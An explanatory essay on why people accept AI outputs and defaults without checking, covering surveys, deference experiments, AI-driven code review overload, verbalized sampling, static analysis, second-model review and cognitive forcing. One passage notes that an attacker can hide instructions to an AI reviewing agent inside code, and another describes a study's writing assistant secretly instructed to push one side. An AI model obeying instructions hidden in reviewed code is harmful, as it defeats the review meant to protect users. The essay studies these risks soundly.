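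Jakesch and colleagues compare a biased writing assistant's suggestions with preselected options on forms, which people tend to leave unchanged. The assistant's bias is harder to notice than a preselected box, because a writer who sees one suggestion at a time can't tell that the assistant always argues for the same side. The bias in the study was deliberately strong. In early trials the model went along with writers who argued firmly for the opposite view, so the researchers added a second hidden instruction to keep it on its assigned side. An ordinary assistant with a slight leaning would probably have less influence.

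### The reasons people give for not checking

In Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, 319 people who used AI at work at least weekly described 936 tasks they had done with it. They said that they had thought critically in 59% of the tasks, for example by testing code or comparing an answer with another source. Lee and colleagues also counted how many people mentioned each obstacle to doing so:

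| Obstacle | People who mentioned it, out of 319 |
|---|---|
| Trusted or relied on the AI | 83 |
| Had difficulty getting a better answer | 72 |
| Couldn't easily judge the answer | 58 |
| Considered the task trivial | 55 |
| Lacked time | 44 |
| Needed the output only for a secondary purpose | 14 |
| Considered checking someone else's job | 11 |

These reasons fit the formula well. People who trust the AI think a fault is unlikely, and people who can't judge or improve an answer gain little from examining it. In a trivial task the loss from a fault is small, and a deadline makes time for checking harder to spare. One sales worker said, "I must reach a certain quota daily or risk losing my job." A marketing worker left verification to another part of the team. That is reasonable if those colleagues do check, but they may assume that the writer already has.

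Among the task-related factors, confidence in the AI was the strongest predictor of whether people reported thinking critically. The odds that they did were roughly halved with each additional point of confidence on a five-point scale. People who were confident in their own ability to do the task or evaluate the answer reported thinking critically more often. These answers are self-reported, and people can't report overlooking a choice they never noticed. The survey also can't show whether confidence caused people to check less.

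Shaw and Nave's other experiments tested two of these explanations by observing behaviour. A limit of 30 seconds per puzzle did not make people follow the chatbot's wrong answers more often (72.3% with the limit, 74.6% without). However, when people rejected the chatbot's answer, those under time pressure were less likely to find the right one.

Giving people a reason to check had a clearer effect. In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected wrong advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% in the control group. Some of the earlier acceptance therefore came from choosing not to make the effort to check, but even participants with the incentive and feedback followed wrong advice more than half the time. The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that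 of the feedback, which also showed people that the chatbot was often wrong.

### More code than people can review

The puzzle experiments gave people one answer at a time, but at work one person may have to review the output of several colleagues, each with a coding agent. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks how this developed at a mid-sized software company, using records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. A pull request is a proposed change to a program that colleagues can examine before someone merges it into the shared code.

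In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Developers had AI coding tools with no spending limit. By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025.

| Measure | Before | April 2026 or latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
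| Typical size in changed lines (median) | 35 | 61 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |

AI may not account for all of the increase. He et al. compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI with that of colleagues in the same months, and put the gain at about 1.46 times. But the company didn't assign the tools at random, and some other statistical methods gave smaller estimates. Developers don't seem to have reached the target just by splitting their work into smaller pull requests, since the pull requests became larger.

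The number of pull requests at the company grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The number of lines to read probably rose even more. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while approvals without comment roughly doubled.

The share of pull requests that no human reviewed rose from 11% to 32%. The total number of pull requests also tripled, so roughly nine times as many went without human review. Some of the increase came from company policy, because late in the period the company began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval. A reviewer who approved a change without comment may still have read the code carefully and found nothing to change.

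This company may be unusual, but studies of open-source projects also report little review. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by a person with AI were closed without an explicit review. Contributors who didn't own the code they were changing submitted 67.5% of these requests. Less established contributors got theirs approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did.

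*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects from 224 organisations involved in AI. About 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use had a human review, and the rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for those with signs of AI use. The gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, so a few very active people may account for it. Among contributors the study calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell below 30%. It had been only about 50% in early 2024, before coding agents came into use, so these contributors already worked with less review than others.

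### Did quality hold up?

At the company He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that reversed earlier work fell slightly, whereas one might expect it to rise if less review had let many more faults through. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix within two weeks than with a new feature. The share of pull requests merged fell from 91% to 85%, which the researchers describe as essentially flat, although the share left unmerged rose by two-thirds.

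These results are good evidence against a sudden rise in obvious failures. If an update breaks a service, customers complain and someone reverses it, whether or not a reviewer read the code. The results are much weaker evidence against a rise in faults that cause no visible failure, such as a missing access rule or a predictable password, because developers reverse a change only after somebody notices a problem.

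Suppose four in every 100 changes contain a serious fault, and people eventually discover half of these faulty changes and reverse them. If the number of faulty changes doubles to eight but people discover only a quarter of them, they still reverse two. The reversal rate stays the same, although six faults remain hidden instead of two.

More favourable explanations are that automated reviewers may have caught the faults people no longer looked for, or that the human reviews that disappeared may never have caught many. The company also labels which changes are AI-written, and may apply that label more often to safer ones. He and colleagues accept that they can't rule out a loss of quality.

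A better test would be to have experts examine random samples of merged changes from before and after the shift, with equal care and without knowing which period each change came from. The result wouldn't depend on how carefully the company's reviewers had checked the changes at the time.

### When accepting is sensible

Shaw and Nave point out that deferring to AI isn't inherently irrational, and their results support this. If the chatbot is right half the time, people with access to it average about 51% accuracy, compared with 45.8% for those who worked alone. If people behaved the same way at other levels of reliability, a chatbot that was right more than about 36% of the time would help on average. Checking every answer from a much better model could take more effort than catching the remaining errors is worth.

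People also seem to choose, to some extent, what they check. In Lee and colleagues' survey, 116 people said they thought critically to avoid bad consequences. One was a pharmacist who feared suspension if a professional document contained errors.

Expertise makes this selection more effective. In the experiment by Perry and colleagues, people with security experience copied 9.2% of the assistant's outputs in the encryption task, while the others copied 22.4%. In the database task the figures were 6.7% and 25.3%, but the two groups differed little in the other three tasks. An experienced developer may also accept a default because it is good. A widely used library or a conventional page layout often suits the job, and examining every such choice would waste much of the time the tool saved.

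But selective checking depends on recognising which outputs are important. A developer may examine a payment page closely and ignore a settings file that contains the database password. Lee and colleagues also warn that people who check only high-stakes work may get too little practice at checking to do it well. This is an old concern about automation, and their survey didn't test it.

### One weakness in many systems

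The formula includes only the loss to the person who decides whether to check. Suppose 1,000 clubs use the same AI service, and its default settings determine whether their sites have an access rule. There is a 10% chance that all 1,000 sites lack the rule and a 90% chance that all of them have it. Each volunteer still faces a 10% risk, and an hour of checking still saves that volunteer's club only $10 on average. All 1,000 volunteers can therefore reasonably decide not to check.

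A shared fault makes an attack more profitable. If preparing an attack costs $5,000 and one club's data is worth $100 to the attacker, a fault found at only one club isn't worth exploiting, but the same fault at 1,000 clubs exposes data worth $100,000. Each club's risk therefore depends partly on how many others accepted the same default.

A shared fault can also be cheaper to repair. If the service corrects every site once one volunteer finds the fault, an hour of checking prevents an average loss of $10,000 instead of $10. If 50 of the 1,000 volunteers checked, each with a 5% chance of catching the fault, the chance that at least one would find it is 92%. Their time would cost $2,000 and the checks would prevent an average loss of about $185,000, but almost all of the benefit would go to other clubs.

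This calculation assumes that the service acts on the report, and according to Palmer, Lovable was slow to do so. It also assumes that the 50 checks are independent. If all the volunteers lack the same knowledge, or ask the same model whether the site is safe, 50 checks may catch little more than one check would.

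## Review practices and the evidence for them

Checking could become worthwhile even for the volunteer with the sports-club website if a better procedure made it faster or more likely to catch a fault. Some practices change the request before the model answers, others ask the model for several answers, and most examine the result afterwards. The evidence for these practices is uneven, and several are only recommendations.

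### Before generation: stating requirements

The simplest way to avoid a default is to specify the detail in the prompt, which takes only a sentence. For example, a user can name the programming language or write that members may read only their own records. *What Prompts Don't Say* found that stated requirements survived a change of model better than unstated ones.

General instructions help less. *Broken by Default* (Blain and Noiseux, 2026) tested five models on the same 50 programming tasks, first without and then with instructions to follow security best practices and guard against integer overflow, which happens when a number becomes too large for the space that holds it. The share of programs with a flaw fell from 64.8% (162 of 250) to 60.8% (152 of 250). Mistral Large improved by 12 percentage points, while Llama 3.3 got worse by 2 points, or one program. Flaws in reserving memory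 hardly changed, even though the instructions mentioned overflow. Security reminders also produced only small gains on SusVibes.

Users also can't state a requirement they don't know about. Forbidding one default may only lead to another, as when Claude replaced the font Inter with Space Grotesk. A tool could help by asking for missing details. When Shin and colleagues tried six services that build websites, only Replit asked for a fuller description if the prompt was too short.

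One proposal is to add "productive friction", meaning deliberate pauses that interrupt the automatic acceptance of a default. Three case studies illustrate it. In one, a user asks for a website for a café in São Paulo. The tool shows contrasting styles, such as colourful patterns and designs based on the city's architecture, and asks the user to choose, instead of immediately building the usual minimalist coffee-shop page. In another, a tool compares a draft with a company's existing design and flags that the draft has rounded corners where the company uses sharp edges.

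The last case concerns the web as a whole. A menu next to the "Generate" button offers small, community-maintained add-ons that each steer the model towards a particular visual tradition. The finished page records the choice, so developers who later collect training data can tell a deliberate style from a default.

These case studies are hypothetical, and Shin and colleagues did not test any of the pauses with users. They based the proposal on their trials of the six services and on 63 sources, 50 of which were non-academic, such as blog posts and forum discussions. Users may click the first option just to get past the question. The proposal also deals with appearance, which users can already see. A question about who may read the members' addresses would probably be more useful, because users can't tell that from the finished page.

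### During generation: asking for several answers

In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) suggest asking the model for several answers, such as five jokes about coffee, and the probability of each. A user who sees all five can tell that the first was only one possibility. A stricter version asks only for answers with a probability below 0.10.

Zhang and colleagues argue that a model's default depends on the form of the request, so it tends to give the most typical joke when asked for one joke and a varied set when asked for a distribution of jokes. When Claude 4 Sonnet listed US states with probabilities, the probabilities were close to each state's frequency in a large collection of pretraining text.

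The method came from an explanation for the lost variety. Psychologists have found that people tend to like what is familiar and easy to process, and Zhang and colleagues call the corresponding preference among raters "typicality bias". They tested for it on 6,874 pairs of answers from a public set of ratings. The answers in each pair responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness score. Raters tended to find an answer more helpful if a base model assigned it a higher probability than the other answer in the pair.

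The bias matters because of how it combines with preference training. Suppose the reward for an answer is its real quality plus α × ln *p*_old(answer), where α is the strength of the bias and *p*_old is the answer's probability before training. Putting this reward into the earlier formula for preference training gives:

p_new(answer) ∝ p_old(answer)^(1 + α/beta) × exp(quality/beta)

If several answers are equally good, only the first factor differs between them. Raising probabilities to a power above 1 has the same effect as lowering the temperature. When α equals β, the power is 2, which corresponds to a temperature of 0.5. "River" then rises from 60% to 90% of the comparisons for time, and to 98% when α is twice β.

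Zhang and colleagues measured α at 0.57 and 0.65, depending on the base model, both clearly above zero. These values can't go directly into the formula, because they are based on likelihood per token, but the formula uses the probability of the whole answer. Two equally correct answers may also differ in clarity, and a clearer answer is probably both easier to predict and more helpful.

Typicality bias is also unlikely to be the whole cause. Zhang and colleagues measured the variety of poems from each training stage of Tülu 3 70B, an openly documented model. The base model scored 45.4%. With ordinary requests, the score fell to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after preference training, so most of the drop came before the model learned from any preferences.

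Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, blame the loss of diversity on the penalty that keeps a model close to its starting version. In its usual form, this penalty makes the model give too much weight to majority opinions. Their explanation is compatible with the one based on rater bias, since a slight bias among raters has a large effect only when beta, the penalty's weight, is small. In contrast, *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025) found that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave as many meaningfully different answers after further preference training as before, and sometimes more. But Meta had already trained that model to follow instructions, and much of the loss may have happened then.

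Whatever the cause, asking for a distribution does increase variety. Across poems, stories and jokes, it made the answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as separate requests did, according to an automatic measure. On the preference-trained Tülu model, the diversity score for poems was about 30% instead of 10.8%. Human raters compared pairs of texts on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

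| Task | One answer per request | Plain list of five | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, the plain list provided over 90% of the improvement, so the probabilities added little. They mattered more for poems and stories.

Other researchers have had mixed results. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) tested simple questions with many valid answers. With up to 100 answers from GPT-4o, a plain request for all the answers reached 92.8% coverage. Also asking for probabilities lowered coverage to 87.2%, and the original Verbalized Sampling prompt reached 77.6%. With a small Llama model, adding probabilities to the plain request helped slightly. *PopGen* (2026), which generated behaviours for AI agents, confirmed the gain in diversity. When the researchers switched to a stronger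 model and asked for answers over several turns, quality improved but diversity fell slightly, perhaps because earlier answers influenced later ones.

Asking for several answers gives someone more to read, and the quality of the answers can fall, although Zhang and colleagues found a smaller drop in larger models. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to judge quality, which may have lowered the scores of unusual texts. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites evidence that models acting as judges prefer predictable text and a style typical of AI.

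A program can do some of the choosing among a model's outputs. *Lost in the Request* (2026) used a model to reword requests to email agents, but the model kept using the same stock opening. The researchers then asked for six versions at a time, assigned each a different approach, and had a program keep the valid version whose opening words they had used least often.

Asking for several options works for opening words because anyone can compare them. A user who can't judge a database setup gains nothing from seeing five, especially if all five lack the same access rule. The main experiments on Verbalized Sampling didn't include software or web design, so its benefits there are uncertain. It is also unsuitable for choosing passwords.

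### Automatic checks

Once the model has produced code, programs can examine it cheaply and repeatedly. Each program looks for particular faults:

| Check | What it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Secret scanner | Text that looks like a password or key | A secret in an unfamiliar form or in a place it doesn't search |
| List of approved packages | A package nobody has approved | A malicious package that someone approved without examining it |
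| Static analysis, which examines code without running it | Patterns that match its rules | A fault for which it has no rule |
| Functional test | A failure in the behaviour it tries | A forbidden action that it doesn't try |

Irregular recommends secret scanning for model-written passwords but offers no test of how many a scanner would catch. Restricting packages to an approved list is safer than checking whether a package exists, because an attacker can register a name that a model invented. However, someone must examine every new package before a developer or agent can use it.

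Static analysis can find some common faults in generated code, such as unused parts and leftover debugging code. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (2025) found that both were frequent in code from models, which was simpler and more repetitive than code from people. The generated code also had more high-severity vulnerabilities, which can be much harder to detect.

Blain and Noiseux ran six established tools on the code from the 50 tasks. They compared the results with those of their own tool, COBALT, which uses a mathematical solver to search for an input that triggers a fault. COBALT proved a flaw in 90 of the 250 programs. The six tools together flagged only two of those 90, and in both cases the warning concerned a different problem from the one COBALT had proved.

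Most of the missed flaws were integer overflows. For example, a program might reserve memory for *n* numbers of 4 bytes each and calculate the size as 4*n*. If the size is a 32-bit number, it can't exceed 4,294,967,295. With *n* = 1,073,741,825, the true result is 4,294,967,300, which wraps around to 4. The program then reserves 4 bytes and tries to store more than a billion numbers there. A rule that searches for dangerous commands misses this flaw, because the command for reserving memory is normal.

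The 97.8% miss rate applies only to the flaws that COBALT is built to find. Blain and Noiseux, who chose that standard, founded the company behind COBALT. Their figures also imply that two of the other tools flagged eight programs that COBALT didn't. The proofs assume 32-bit sizes, but most current computers use 64 bits, so some of these overflows may not occur in practice. However, in a separate check, the researchers successfully exploited six of seven selected flaws.

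A tool that checks only the code cannot reliably detect a missing access rule, because such rules may be defined in the database settings.

### Review by a second model

Asking another model for a review takes little effort, and the model can look for faults that no rule covers. *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026) used Claude Code as its reviewer because people without expertise who generate code with a model will probably review it with one too. A model's review is not equivalent to static analysis or an expert's review.

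Models can recognise many of their own mistakes when asked separately to review their code. Blain and Noiseux returned 89 of the proven flaws to the models that had written them and asked for a security review. The models identified 70 (78.7%), ranging from all 17 for Mistral Large to 12 of 18 for GPT-4o. But every program in this test had a flaw, so a model that called all code unsafe would have scored 100%. The test can't measure how many false alarms a user would face with ordinary code.

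*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested whether a second review finds more errors when a different model does it. The test used 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6 (code, tutorials and presentation scripts), each with five planted errors. Two reviews by the same Claude model, in fresh conversations, found 64 of the 150 errors (42.7%), while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 (56.7%).

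The mixed pair did not find significantly more errors than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so what helped may have been GPT-5.4's skill as a reviewer rather than the difference between the models. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small model from Google, scored no higher than Claude reviewing its own work. Claude scored only 1.5 percentage points higher when it reviewed in a new conversation, as people often recommend, than when it reviewed in the original one, and that difference could be chance.

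Song reports serious problems with the data. Song excluded one set of Claude's reviews because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that created the result files. Claude's remaining reviews have no original output to check them against. The errors were also planted, so they may differ from the omissions a model makes by default. Even the mixed pair missed 65 of the 150 errors.

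A second reviewer adds little if it misses the same faults as the first. As in the forecasting experiments, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that different models' errors overlap. On one public leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, according to Song's summary. If they had picked at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question, they would have agreed a third of the time. More accurate models had more similar errors, so two leading models from different companies may be less independent than one would expect. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time, although they had no publicly known connection.

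*The End of Code Review* (2026) nevertheless argues that coding agents can replace human inspection. It recommends using several agents, preferably based on different models, and requiring them all to agree before a change goes ahead. It also recommends training reviewing agents to report uncertainty, because a model may approve a change without comment when a person would usually mention their doubts. The paper acknowledges that models from one family may miss the faults they tend to produce, and that an attacker can hide instructions to the reviewing agent in the code. Requiring agreement doesn't solve the first problem if all the agents have learned the same default.

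A model may be a particularly poor reviewer of style. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* cites research showing that models favour their own writing and that of related models. A model asked whether a paragraph sounds natural may therefore approve wording that a human reader finds repetitive.

### Making people decide first

Human review can fail because the reviewer sees the AI's answer before forming an opinion. "Cognitive forcing" is meant to prevent this by making people think at the moment of decision, for instance with a checklist or a delay. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested it with 199 people online. They showed participants photographs of meals and asked them to swap the ingredient highest in carbohydrates for a similar-tasting one that had few.

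A simulated AI suggested a replacement and explained it, but was wrong on a quarter of the questions because it had failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates. Some participants saw the suggestion immediately. Others had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see it. The results for identifying the right ingredient to remove were:

| Result | Suggestion shown immediately | Cognitive forcing | No AI |
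|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 64% | 48% | – |
| Right answers when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Right answers on all questions | 56% | 57% | 42% |

Cognitive forcing more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong, but people without AI still did much better on those questions. It made almost no difference to accuracy across all the questions. Judging from the averages, accuracy on questions where the AI was right fell from roughly 72% to 67%, so cognitive forcing may also have led people to reject some good advice. Forcing people to decide is therefore most useful where a wrong answer does far more harm than a delay or an unnecessary doubt.

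The three forms of forcing did not differ significantly, so this experiment doesn't show that deciding first is better than waiting. Participants found the systems with forcing more complex. They also tended to prefer and trust the AI more in the conditions where they did worse when its suggestions were wrong, which gives companies a reason not to add forcing. On the full task of choosing both ingredients, forcing helped people who enjoy demanding mental work more than those who don't, although both groups improved at finding the ingredient to remove.

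This experiment is also the closest evidence for productive friction, but choosing ingredients from a list is very different from reading generated code. A code reviewer could apply the idea by writing down who should have access to each table before opening the proposed change. The reviewer would then know what to look for, which matters most when the fault is an omission. This is only a recommendation, because the experiment didn't test programmers or code.

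### Rules and developers' audits

An institution can make the people who submit text responsible for checking it. In August 2025, English Wikipedia adopted a rule that allows administrators to delete model-written pages that nobody has reviewed, without the usual week of discussion. The rule relies on clear signs, such as sentences addressed to the chatbot's user or references that can't exist. Administrators can confirm these signs much faster than they could check every claim on the page, which makes the rule practical for volunteers.

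Wikipedia's rule also has limited reach, because an author can avoid it by deleting "Certainly, here is" and replacing the false references without checking anything else. But Wikipedia at least treats these signs as sufficient reason to act, whereas publishers had acted on few of the papers in Glynn's collection.

Model developers can look for defaults before users meet them. OpenAI searched for mentions of goblins only after it learned from complaints and an employee's suspicion which words to count. A more systematic audit would send the same open-ended request many times and count how often each output appears. An output that appears in 10% of answers has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 29 attempts, while one that appears in 1% needs 299 attempts for the same chance. Outsiders can run this kind of audit too, as Irregular did with passwords.

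Such an audit finds repeated words more easily than repeated omissions, and the developer still has to remove any habit it finds. Slocum and colleagues propose changing the training so that developers can separately adjust how varied a model's answers are and how close the model stays to its starting version. They report more varied output and better results on difficult tasks where a model gets several attempts. This could weaken many defaults at once, although more variety would not by itself make the code secure.

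### Reviewing a generated sign-up page

Suppose a volunteer asks a coding agent to "make a sign-up page for our running club that saves members' names and email addresses in a database." The request specifies a page, two pieces of information and a database. The agent decides everything else, including whether members need an account. In this example, it gives each member an account with a password.

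The volunteer can ask the agent to list every decision that the request didn't mention, then ask a different model what is missing from the list. Either list may be incomplete, but this method doesn't rely on the models to approve the result. The table puts hidden choices with the most serious consequences first.

| Choice the volunteer didn't request | Visible on the page? | Cost of a bad choice | Check |
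|---|---|---|---|
| Who can read or change members' records | No | High | Try forbidden requests with two test accounts and while signed out |
| The database's administrator password | No | High | Replace it using a secure generator, then run a secret scanner |
| How the site stores members' passwords | No | High | Use an established login service, or ask a developer to check |
| How the site passes typed text to the database | No | High | Run static analysis and test with text that contains database commands |
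| Which packages the site installs | No | High if one is malicious | Compare each with an approved list |
| The reply to an address that is already registered | Only if someone tries it | Medium | Sign up twice and see whether the reply reveals who is a member |
| Extra questions, such as date of birth | Yes | Medium | Remove any that the club doesn't need |
| Programming language and framework | No | Low for a small club | Ask whoever will maintain the site |
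| Welcome text | Yes | Low, unless it invents facts | Read it once and check names, dates and prices |
| Colours, fonts and layout | Yes | Low | Look at the page on a computer and a phone |

The harm ratings would change for another organisation. A design studio might lose customers over a generic page, and a hospital's extra questions could expose far more sensitive information.

For the first row, the agent can turn the forbidden requests from the Alice and Bob example into a test with two invented members. The test should also include a request from Alice to change Bob's record, because Wiz could still edit other people's posts on Moltbook after the first fix.

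The agent might write a test that makes only permitted requests, so the volunteer should first run it on a copy of the site with the access rule switched off. If the test still passes, it isn't checking the rule. The copy should contain only invented members.

With this procedure, the volunteer would spend half an hour, worth $20, on a test. If the test catches a missing rule 80% of the time, and the risk and the loss from a leak are the same as before, it prevents an average loss of $160, compared with $10 in the earlier calculation. The 80% is an assumption, but the test would be worth running even if it caught the fault only 15% of the time.

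The other high-stakes rows need different kinds of help. A program can replace the database password and check the package list. A volunteer probably can't judge whether the site stores members' passwords safely. Blain and Noiseux used a precomputed table to recover a six-letter password from one common but unsuitable form of storage in a hundredth of a millisecond. With an established login service, the agent doesn't have to choose how to store passwords. Without one, it is worth paying a developer to review that part of the site.

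The page's appearance needs little checking, because the volunteer will see it anyway. The club can keep purple buttons and a row of icon cards if members can read the page and sign up. If the club wants something more distinctive, the volunteer can ask for five different designs and choose one.
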